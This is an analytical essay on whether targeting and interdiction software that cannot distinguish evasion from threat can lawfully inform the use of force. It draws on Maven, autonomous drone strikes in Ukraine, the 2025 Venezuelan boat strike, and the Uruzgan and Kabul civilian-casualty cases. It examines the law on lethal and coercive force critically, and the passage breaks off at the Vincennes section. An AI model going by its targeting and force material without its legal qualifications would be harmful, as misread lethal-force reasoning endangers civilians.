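# Can a system that cannot tell evasion from threat be used safely in decisions on force?

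## The systems and the question

Armed forces, coastguards and police rely on software to sort sensor data and flag ships, vehicles, aircraft or people that might be dangerous. Part of the evidence is behaviour, such as a change of course, a burst of speed, or a transponder (the radio device that broadcasts a ship's or aircraft's identity and position) that stops transmitting. People trying to get away often behave like attackers, so a system may be unable to tell escape from attack. The question is whether such a system may still inform, or make, decisions to kill, disable, stop or detain.

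Suppose a small boat is crossing open water when a patrol aircraft comes into view. The boat turns back and speeds up, and the aircraft's software marks it as a threat on the operator's screen. The turn is evasion, which is behaviour meant to avoid being seen, stopped or hit. A threat is a person or object about to use force, as the rules for the operation define it. If the people aboard are frightened fishermen, the mark is a false alarm, meaning that the system has flagged a threat that does not exist. If they are about to open fire and the software does not mark the boat, that is a missed threat.

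Evasion and threat can occur together, since an attacker may also try to avoid being seen. A coastguard may have good reason to stop smugglers, so a system that marks their boat as worth stopping is correct, but marking it as about to attack, based on the same track, would be a false alarm.

Something close to this scene happened in September 2025. Savage and Cooper, writing for The New York Times, reported that a Venezuelan boat had altered course and appeared to have turned around before US forces attacked it, apparently because the people aboard had spotted a military aircraft. A source in CBS News' *Alleged drug-smuggling boat from Venezuela was turning back* described the same sequence and said that the forces hit the boat repeatedly. President Trump said that 11 people died. His administration justified the strike with its claims about who was aboard and what they were bringing, and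 the Pentagon did not answer a question about the turn. The CBS account mentions no software, so the case is evidence only that crews and commanders already face this situation. The strike was part of a long campaign against alleged drug boats that had killed at least 240 people by late October 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*.

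### From detection to force

Six steps lead from the first sensor reading to the use of force. A sensor detects something on the water. An operator or a program identifies it as a boat. Tracking joins successive sightings into a path with a course and a speed. A person or a program then assesses what the path means, and this is the step where the word "threat" first applies. The next step is a decision to ignore, watch, hail, stop or shoot at the boat, and a person or a machine then carries it out.

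When the sequence ends in a strike, soldiers and journalists call it the kill chain. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, defines this as the process of designating, identifying and striking targets. A planned air campaign divides the work among many people, and Defense One (2026) lists the steps in the American version. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. When a boat turns away, there is no time for most of this staff work, and one crew may have to handle the whole sequence in minutes.

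In either setting, people late in the sequence work from what earlier people or programs have passed on. A lawyer who is told of a boat labelled "threat" will advise on a threat, unless somebody goes back to the boat's track. Early steps, such as establishing that the object is a boat and that it is heading north, are easier to check than assessment. Assessment concerns what the people aboard are about to do, which no sensor records, and that is where evasion gets confused with threat.

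Software can take one of three roles in the sequence. It can cue attention by drawing a box around the boat and leaving the rest to the operator. It can recommend, by ranking the boat above other contacts or proposing a response. Or it can act, by applying force itself. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, classifies systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system does nothing until a person completes the action. With a human on the loop, it makes some decisions, but a person can always intervene. With the human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets by itself after activation. The entry describes the difference between "on" and "out of" as one of degree, because some weapons allow human control but work much faster than a person can monitor and react.

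That concession matters for any system that is promised to have human approval. Human control is meaningful when a person has the information, time, authority and ability to change the outcome. It is nominal when the procedure requires a person's approval but that approval cannot change anything in practice. Even an operator with enough time and authority may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

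### Three types of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's definition, quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), uses nearly the same wording and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. *Warfare*, however, calls systems with a human on the loop semi-autonomous, so a reviewer who sees that term in a supplier's brochure should ask how the supplier defines it.

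In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes weapons that apply force when sensor readings of their surroundings fit a generalised "target profile". The profile can consist of a shape, a heat or radar signature, or the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle, so movement can be part of the trigger. The user knows the profile but cannot determine in advance who or what will match it. Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as a crude example.

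A current and much less crude example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Weapons of this kind have mostly been used under conditions that keep the evasion problem small. Militaries typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, with an operator watching. An incoming missile has no innocent reason to be there, though a speedboat might.

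A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who decides. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform, which Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video, and each object they label appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. When the user selects a detected target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface.

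Most of that labelling identifies objects. But Maven also contains large language models, and CSIS cites a former chief technology officer of the Maven programme at a US intelligence agency who said that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. That use moves the software from identifying objects to helping assess intent.

An interdiction aid is a decision-support system that flags vessels, vehicles or people for officers to stop or intercept. For example, the European Maritime Safety Agency runs a service that checks ships' reported positions for patterns such as a sudden change of course and alerts the authorities that use it. Such an alert informs a coercive decision, meaning one to stop, board, disable, detain or otherwise compel someone by force or the threat of it. A mistake usually leads to a needless boarding, but the result is much worse if the officers who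 receive the alert assume that unusual behaviour is dangerous.

### What is in use in 2026

Militaries now use decision-support systems in large air campaigns. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before. After a month, the total stood at 13,000 (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Senior officials said that the system identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

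Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quote him at the start of a study of decision support. His statement establishes who approves a strike, but not how much that person can find out first. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many teams work in parallel, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on a given target. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. CSIS are more confident and write that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But they give figures only for speed and staffing, not for how often labels are wrong. In exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in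 the Iraq war.

Autonomous systems have also reportedly killed people in Ukraine. The earlier event dates from 2024 and became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut and switched to a mode in which they attacked whatever they found in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that they had no video feed or link to an operator, and that the company has not repeated the trial. Nobody saw the attack. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the conclusion that the quadcopters had killed them rests on that inspection. The whole account comes from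 Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in drones, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) sensibly adds "if true" to it.

There is more physical evidence for the later event. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine documented these as the first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with experimental autonomous targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks and had no link to it in flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

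Under the ICRC's definition, this was an autonomous weapon only if it selected the target itself, rather than steering itself to one a person had already fixed. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. They may well be right, but they are on one side of the war.

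Neither event involved a mistake about intent. The quadcopters would have attacked a fleeing soldier as readily as one taking aim, because nobody had programmed them to tell the difference, and the Russian drone was searching for fuel tanks. The two reports suggest that weapons which select their own targets have spread from the empty sea and sky where Phalanx operates to places with people in them.

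### Two ways to divide the question

The system's error about the boat may be fixable. Perhaps the developers trained the system on too few fishing vessels, or the program ignores a camera image that shows nets on the deck. In either case, the information was there and a better program would use it. But perhaps a frightened crew and an attacking crew produce the same track and the same image. If *x* is everything the sensors record and *f* is the program, then the output *f*(*x*) is the same for both boats, so every possible program either flags both or flags neither. More training data or computing power would not change this, nor would a human reviewer who sees only *x*.

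Where the limit is of this kind, improvement has to come from outside the program, such as from a closer look, a radio call or more time. The system can also abstain, which means it reports the case as undecided instead of choosing a label. Some tracks will be easy to tell apart and others will overlap. How much the overlap matters depends on the base rate, the share of observed cases that really are threats. Developers and users should use testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks they make before and during a system's use, to find out how much of the error comes from faults in the system and how much from the limit.

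"Safely" also has more than one meaning. If it means without error, no system or human crew qualifies. If it means better than people, someone has to test both on the same cases and decide which errors to count, because a system might miss half as many threats as people do but raise twice as many false alarms.

The remaining sense of "safe" is that each use is lawful, which a good average does not establish. The law of armed conflict includes distinction, the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objectives. The ICRC holds that whoever uses an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it could make will comply with the law, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Crews acting in self-defence work under rules of engagement, which permit force against hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent use of force. How far evasion counts as evidence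 of hostile intent is a separate legal question. A supplier who calls a system safe may mean any of these senses, and a test that supports one may provide no evidence for the others.

People who work on these systems disagree about what to do with them. The ICRC wants a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the states now talking in Geneva to negotiate a treaty, with liability for the companies that build the weapons. He disputes the argument that, because operators remain responsible for what the weapons they deploy do, existing law suffices. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts decision support but calls for analysts who know when to question a recommendation. CSET would put more decision support into command centres during real operations and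 learn from the results.

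## What evasion permits in law

A reviewer has to settle which rules will govern a system's use before asking how well it works. A soldier in battle may lawfully shoot a running man whom a police officer would have to let go. The man may move in exactly the same way in both cases, so no sensor can detect from his movement which rules apply.

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, governs attacks on the enemy. Human rights law and national law govern policing, which continues during wars. Rules on self-defence apply in both settings. In *Defending the Boundary*, a Geneva Academy study of autonomous weapons, Brehm (2017) argues that humanitarian law would never be the only standard for judging such weapons and often would not be the main one. For example, if a sensor tower protecting an army camp detects someone at the fence, that person may be an enemy scout or a thief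 after diesel, and different rules apply to each.

The choice between humanitarian law and human rights law also affects how much a commander can leave to a machine. Humanitarian law permits force against categories of people, such as enemy fighters, and a weapon can, at least in principle, select targets by category. Human rights law requires a justification for using force against each particular person, and Brehm concludes that it leaves very little scope for autonomous weapons. In her view, a person must take an active part each time a state uses force outside hostilities. Approval of a system therefore does not carry over from one setting to another, for example from a navy's use against enemy speedboats to a coastguard's use.

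### Armed conflict

Enemy fighters may be attacked because they belong to an armed force, whatever they are doing at the time, so evasion neither creates nor removes the permission to attack them. According to Just Security's *Legal Flaws in the Trump Administration's Notice to Congress*, an analysis in a US online law journal, international law would even allow killing them at home, as long as the expected loss of civilian life was not disproportionate to the military gain. If a crew knows from other evidence that a boat belongs to the enemy's navy, a strike on it does not become unlawful because a system mistook the boat's escape for an attack.

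Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers a person who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend himself. The protection holds only if he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape, so a captured soldier who runs loses it. Even then, under the Third Geneva Convention, his guards may use weapons against him only as an extreme measure and after a warning.

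The law treats civilians differently. Article 51 protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and running away is not taking part. A farmer who runs when soldiers appear has good reason to do so, and he is still a civilian.

When the soldiers are in doubt about whether the running figure is a farmer or a fighter, Article 50 requires them to treat him as a civilian. His running seldom resolves the doubt, because farmers and fighters both want to keep away from soldiers. A system's abstention therefore has legal value, because it alerts the person receiving the output to the doubt, and that person can then apply the rule. If the system must always pick a label, the person who has to act on its output cannot see that doubt.

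States disagree about how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect his own troops. The United States has never ratified the protocol. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains any presumption of civilian status, according to one post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series. Another post in the series quotes the manual's objection that such a presumption would require more certainty from soldiers than "the realities of war" allow. The 2016 edition still ruled out attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative considerations.

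In 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and added a presumption of civilian status to its Law of War Manual. When it announced the change, it said the law does not stop commanders from acting quickly on a good-faith assessment of what they know at the time.

On any of these readings, someone must be able to point to information that indicates a lawful target. A machine's label does not count as such information if farmers and fighters produce the same track, because the label adds no information beyond the track.

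### Self-defence

Self-defence rules let a crew use force against anyone, whatever their status, who attacks or is about to attack. The US standing rules of engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people and property. A threat of force meant to impede the mission also counts. Under the rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and a crew judges imminence from all the facts and circumstances it knows at the time.

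That wording leaves much to the crew's judgment, and a "threat" label from a machine could easily decide the matter. Evasion by itself does not meet the definition, because a boat that turns away and opens the distance is usually losing whatever ability it had to shoot. There are exceptions. A missile boat may move off to fire from farther away, or the crew may know that the same vessel attacked someone an hour ago. In those cases the missiles or the earlier attack are the evidence of intent, and the turn is merely consistent with it.

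Under the same rules, when time and circumstances permit, crews should warn an apparent attacker and give it a chance to withdraw. A boat that turns away after such a warning is doing what the crew asked. Software that treats every sharp turn as a sign of danger would count compliance as evidence of an attack. Crews may pursue the other force only while it continues its hostile acts or still shows hostile intent.

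Soldiers can miss a real threat or see one where there is none. *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994), a thesis by a US Army lawyer, pairs a case of each mistake. The missed threat came at Beirut airport in October 1983, when a truck circled a car park twice, gathered speed and broke through a wire barrier towards the US Marines' headquarters. The truck's movement was a real warning, but the sentries had received contradictory rules and did not fire. The truck bomb killed 241 people.

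In the other case, on 14 February 1993, an American platoon was searching a Somali village for weapons when its leader saw two men running away between the buildings of an abandoned military compound. He ordered a chase, and he and a sergeant fired into the air to make the men stop. Specialist James Mowris followed one of them into the bushes and fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt. The shot killed the man, Osman Asir, who was unarmed.

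A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, though the officer who had convened it later set the conviction aside. The panel also found that Mowris's superiors had used warning shots "to halt fleeing civilians who were suspect only because they were running away", and that this was contrary to standards of due care and showed negligence in the chain of command. On this view, if running away is the only ground for suspicion, it does not justify a warning shot on land, let alone a shot aimed at a person.

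Martins draws a lesson about training from the platoon, whose soldiers had not understood the written rules or practised applying them. He argues that people under fire fall back on what repeated or powerful experience has taught them. An operator's experience includes the alerts on his screen. If these have marked hundreds of fleeing boats as threats, a well-drafted rule on hostile intent may do little to stop him treating flight as a threat.

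### Policing on land

Police officers have much less freedom to shoot than soldiers attacking an enemy. Principle 9 of the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN congress adopted in 1990, allows officers to use firearms against people only in response to grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Officers may shoot to prevent an escape only if the person already presents such a danger and less extreme means would not work. They may shoot with intent to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The principles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them.

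The US Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis police officer shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect, as he climbed a fence at night. The officer was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed and fired to stop him escaping, which Tennessee law allowed. Justice White wrote that "it is not better that all felony suspects die than that they escape". The Court held that police may not use deadly force to prevent an escape unless they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or to others.

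The European Court of Human Rights applied the same idea in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005). Two conscripts serving short sentences for absence without leave had run off from a building site. They were unarmed and had no record of violence. A military police officer who came to arrest them shot both dead as they fled. The Court ruled that police may not use lethal force against a fugitive who they know poses no threat to life or limb and is not suspected of a violent offence, even if they lose the chance to arrest him. It also faulted the regulations, which allowed officers to shoot at a fugitive however minor his offence. The second finding matters to a reviewer because a state can violate the right to life through the rules it writes, and the settings of an alert system work much like rules.

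In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court called headlong flight "the consummate act of evasion" and held that a man's unprovoked flight in an area known for drug dealing justified a brief stop. Four of the nine justices disagreed with that result, noting that innocent people also run from the police, some because they think the police are dangerous. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Court accepted that an officer could ram a fleeing driver's speeding car because the chase endangered bystanders. That decision relied on the manner of driving, which a sensor can measure, and did not require guessing the driver's intentions.

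### Stopping a ship

At sea, officers first need a legal ground for stopping the vessel. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the authority of the state whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a warship to board a foreign vessel on a short list of grounds, including suspected piracy and lack of nationality, and the flag state can also consent. Turning away from a patrol is not on the list. Many smuggling boats fly no flag, which often gives a coastguard a ground for boarding whether or not the boat turned away.

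Officers may then escalate in stages. They first signal the ship to stop by sound, light or radio. If it does not stop, they may fire warning shots across its bow. Disabling fire, aimed at the engine or steering, is a last resort.

The leading judgment is *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea delivered in 1999. The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. In October 1997 a Guinean patrol boat chased it and fired live ammunition at it without giving any of the required signals or warnings. The officers met no resistance when they boarded, but they still fired on the deck and shot at the engine to stop it, and two people suffered serious injuries. The tribunal noted that the ship was heavily laden and could make at most 10 knots, so the officers could have caught and boarded it without much trouble. It held that Guinea had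 used excessive force. Officers must avoid force as far as possible, and when they cannot, they must use no more than is reasonable and necessary. Even when force is a last resort, they must first give a warning and make every effort not to endanger life.

An interdiction aid needs to account for whether a crew turned away before or after officers signalled it to stop. A crew that keeps running after a clear signal has refused to stop, and officers may take the next step. Without a signal, turning away shows at most that the crew would rather not meet the patrol. Software that does not record whether and when officers gave a signal cannot distinguish these cases, however good its tracking is.

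### The strike of 2 September 2025

All these bodies of law come up in the dispute over the Venezuelan boat that turned back before US forces destroyed it. Officers watched the boat on live video, and an admiral gave the order after consulting a military lawyer. Nobody has alleged that an AI system made an error. The case is useful because both sides have had to explain what the turn proves, as they would if software had flagged it.

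The Pentagon attacked the boat with a plane that had civilian-looking paint and carried its weapons inside the fuselage, The New York Times (2026) reported. According to The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, the plane came down low enough for the people on the boat to notice it. They may have turned back because they took it for a police plane, or because they were frightened. Admiral Frank Bradley, who oversaw the operation, later acknowledged to lawmakers that the boat had turned back, CNN (2025) reported.

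The government wrote its legal opinion after the strike. *Opinion & Order*, by the federal judge Engelmayer (2026), gives the dates. President Trump authorised force against criminal groups on 25 July. The defence secretary ordered strikes on 5 August, in an order that reportedly did not require forces to identify anyone aboard. The Justice Department issued the opinion, a memorandum, on 5 September, three days after the strike. The memorandum was still secret when the judge wrote in October 2026, so outsiders have to rely on official notices and statements.

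The administration's main argument is that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report from the American Society of International Law, quotes the notices to Congress, which describe the cartels as "non-state armed groups", the alleged smugglers as "unlawful combatants", and the drug traffic as an armed attack on the United States. If this were right, the boat's turn would not matter legally, because forces may attack retreating fighters.

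Critics reply that there is no such conflict. As Just Security explains, a conflict between a state and a non-state group requires a group with a real command structure and armed violence that is both intense and protracted. Selling drugs is not armed violence, even though it kills people. The society's report adds that even in a conflict the smugglers would be civilians, whom forces could attack only while they took a direct part in hostilities or if they had a continuous combat role. Pentagon officials reportedly told Congress that they needed to show only a connection to a designated group, even one "three hops away from a known member". When someone at another briefing asked whether some of the 11 people aboard might have been human trafficking victims, a rear admiral on the Joint Staff answered, "They could be", according to The Intercept. An officer who thinks so has the kind of doubt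 that the civilian presumption addresses.

On the public record, the critics have the stronger case, because the administration has not identified an armed attack, in the ordinary sense, by any cartel. It has also told Congress that the strikes are not "hostilities" under the law that limits military action without congressional approval. "Hostilities" is a term of US domestic law here, so the two positions do not directly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile.

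The other argument is self-defence, and the boat's turn matters a great deal to it. Bloomberg's *Trump Declares Cartels in 'Armed Conflict' Against US Military* (2025) quotes the October 2025 notice, which cites "self-defense and defense of others against the ongoing attacks" by the cartels. Secretary of State Rubio had called suspected smugglers "an immediate threat". But in Savage and Cooper's *Boat suspected of smuggling drugs is said to have turned* (2025), two former heads of the Navy's legal service questioned this. "If someone is retreating, where's the 'imminent threat' then?" asked Rear Admiral Donald Guter. Rear Admiral James McPherson said that even if bringing in cocaine could count as an attack, the threat had gone once the boat turned back.

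CNN's sources say Bradley told lawmakers that the boat was going to meet a larger vessel bound for Suriname, and that the drugs might still have reached the United States from there. US forces never found the larger vessel, and American drug officials say that Suriname routes mainly supply Europe. More importantly, the argument fails to show hostile intent even if every fact in it is true, because a possible later delivery of cocaine is not an imminent use of force.

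Bradley used similar reasoning about two men who survived the first explosion and clung to the wreck for about 45 minutes before a second missile killed them. The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* reports his view that they could have drifted to land or to another boat with the remaining cocaine and rejoined "the fight". The Pentagon's manual forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who are helpless, but that rule offers very little protection if drifting counts as a return to the fight.

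According to the same article, the secret memorandum treats the drugs, rather than the crew, as the target because cartels can buy weapons with the proceeds. That argument would again make the turn irrelevant, but it still requires an armed conflict.

Without an armed conflict, the ordinary rules for stopping boats apply. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) describes the campaign as an unlawful extension of military force into law enforcement. The US Coast Guard still intercepts suspected drug boats in the same waters, detains the crews and seizes the cargo, using force only in limited circumstances. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that states may intentionally use lethal force only as a last resort against people who pose an imminent threat to life. By that standard, the turn might have justified a closer look, or a signal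 to stop if there was a legal ground for boarding.

The dispute also affects how a reviewer should read a supplier's accuracy figures. Suppose a developer had trained a system to flag "threats" in Rubio's sense, meaning boats that carry drugs. If this boat was carrying cocaine, flagging it would count as correct in every test, although nobody aboard was about to use force. The reviewer therefore needs a written definition of "threat" as used in the test labels, and has to compare it with the law that will govern the planned use.

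### Evasion and force in each setting

| Setting | What evasion proves | What force it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict, known enemy fighter | Nothing new, since other evidence has settled the person's status | Attack is lawful with or without evasion |
| Armed conflict, captured fighter who tries to escape | That the protection of Article 41 has lapsed | Weapons as an extreme measure, after a warning, if the person is a prisoner of war |
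| Armed conflict, known civilian | Nothing that removes protection | None |
| Armed conflict, status unknown | Very little, since civilians and fighters both avoid soldiers | None by itself; in case of doubt the person counts as a civilian, though Britain requires substantial doubt |
| Self-defence under US rules of engagement | Not hostile intent by itself; after a warning, it may be compliance | None, unless other evidence shows a threat of imminent force |
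| Policing on land | Possible wrongdoing, depending on the circumstances | In US law, sometimes a brief stop; firearms only if the person endangers life |
| Policing at sea, before a signal to stop | That the crew may want to avoid contact | None; officers may signal the vessel to stop if they have a legal ground |
| Policing at sea, after a clear signal | Refusal to stop | Warning shots, then disabling fire as a last resort, after a further warning and with every effort to spare life |

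## Past strikes in which ordinary movement was read as attack

Evasion alone does not justify lethal force in self-defence, but crews have to apply that rule quickly and with partial information. Sometimes they mistake ordinary movement for a sign of imminent attack. Official investigators have reconstructed three American cases in detail: an air strike on a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010, a drone strike in Kabul in 2021, and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in 1988. In each case, people made the judgment with help from sensors and software.

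### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At about three in the morning, helicopters dropped a dozen US special forces soldiers and some 30 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted calls suggested that fighters in the area were gathering for an attack. A few miles north, more than two dozen villagers were travelling in two SUVs and a pickup truck. They included shopkeepers, students, people going to see doctors, and families with small children. Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban have persecuted. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, writes that they travelled together and in the dark for safety.

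The crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted the vehicles at about five o'clock. A Predator drone then followed them for more than three hours. Its crew sat in Nevada, and analysts called screeners watched the same video in Florida. The army captain in command on the ground could not see the convoy and relied on what the drone's pilot told his radio controller. The timeline below draws on The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a reconstruction by the journalist David Cloud, and Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory.

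| Time | What happened | What the Americans made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 05:08 | Two drivers flash their headlights | Grounds for suspicion; by 05:14 the captain intends to destroy the vehicles |
| 05:15 | The infrared camera shows a warm spot in one vehicle | The pilot thinks it may be a rifle |
| 05:37 | The screeners report a child, then two | The drone crew doubts it, and the pilot passes on "possible" children |
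| 05:41 | People move about at the back of the pickup | The pilot reports the potential use of human shields |
| 06:15 | The travellers stop to pray | The crew takes this as a sign of the Taliban |
| 07:40 | Nobody has clearly identified a weapon | The captain declares "positive identification", citing weapons, the number of men and the intercepted calls |
| 08:43 | The convoy has changed direction and is 12 miles from the soldiers | The crew assumes that it is trying to outflank them |
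| Shortly before 09:00 | Helicopters fire on the convoy | The crew believes that it is watching wounded fighters, until it sees women and children |

The travellers were on a roundabout route to the country's main highway. By the time of the strike they had been driving west for almost three hours and were 21 kilometres from Khod, according to Holder. (The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* gave the distance as seven miles.) An imminent attack would be unlikely to begin this way. But the crew, which had interpreted the drive towards the soldiers as an approach, now interpreted the drive away from them as a flanking move, so the change of direction did not weaken its belief that an attack was coming.

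The word "flanking" also had a legal use. Under the rules of engagement, the captain needed evidence of hostile intent, and Holder argues that the crew described the vehicles' movements in terms that would supply it. He says that people who concentrated on meeting the criteria for a strike never seriously asked whether the travellers might be harmless, though he does not accuse anyone of knowingly targeting civilians. He concedes that one case cannot show how common this is.

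Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US Army, found that the captain did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the drone's personnel "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force. Command posts that should have checked this assessment did not. McHale called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" but found no breach of the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement. Six officers received reprimands or admonishments.

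The crew's commanding officer disputed the blame, arguing that the radio controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike before the drone arrived. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* finds merit in both accounts. That seems right, since the captain had announced, six minutes after the headlights flashed, that he intended to destroy the vehicles. The crew adopted a suspicion that others already held and then strengthened it.

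The death toll remains uncertain. The American count was 15 or 16 dead and 12 wounded. Elders from the victims' villages named 23 dead, including boys aged three and four. In the official summary of McHale's findings, the toll was "up to 23", and the army made 23 payments to the families of people killed.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In Kabul the Americans watched for twice as long before striking. Three days before the strike, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. In the 36 hours before the strike, officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks by the local branch of Islamic State, General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly, but this narrowed the search very little because the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan, as Just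 Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out.

As many as six drones were watching a suspected Islamic State compound when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. A New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald found that the compound was most likely the home of his boss, who had asked him to collect a laptop. McKenzie maintained that the compound was associated with Islamic State, and a senior official said analysts were considering whether the safe house was actually next door.

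Once the strike cell had picked out the car, it began to read ordinary events as preparations for an attack. A man handed over a computer bag, which looked suspicious because the airport bomber had used one. Ahmadi and his colleagues unloaded jugs at an office at about the time an intelligence report said that an Islamic State leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with what analysts took for explosives. The load was probably water containers, which Ahmadi filled because the supply at his home was unreliable. Analysts also concluded from his "erratic route" that he was trying to evade surveillance, according to a Central Command file that The New York Times obtained and Common Dreams summarised.

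Ahmadi was running errands and giving colleagues lifts. The analysts mistook his ordinary driving for evasion, then wrongly took evasion as a sign of a threat. Even a system that could perfectly separate evasion from threat would have needed to recognise that his driving was neither.

At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike cell saw a large fireball and reported a secondary explosion, which suggested that the car had been carrying a bomb. Central Command's investigators later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

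The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to interpret new evidence to fit). The assessment of the car had rested mainly on interpreting intelligence and eight hours of observed movement. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of law. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing and a review of how crews check for civilians.

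Some authors suspect that AI had a role in the Kabul strike, but nobody has established this. The inspector general's public findings do not mention AI.

McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, whereas Said stressed how little time the cell had. Both were partly right. The cell had eight hours to watch the car but did not use that time to find out whose buildings the car was visiting, and the analysts did not know that one was the aid group's office. More observation of the same kind gave them more material to fit to their belief, which a list of aid offices could have contradicted.

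Some contrary evidence existed but did not reach the decision-makers in time. Said told reporters that a careful review of the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, the support teams could send the strike cell more context only through a secure chat.

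### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

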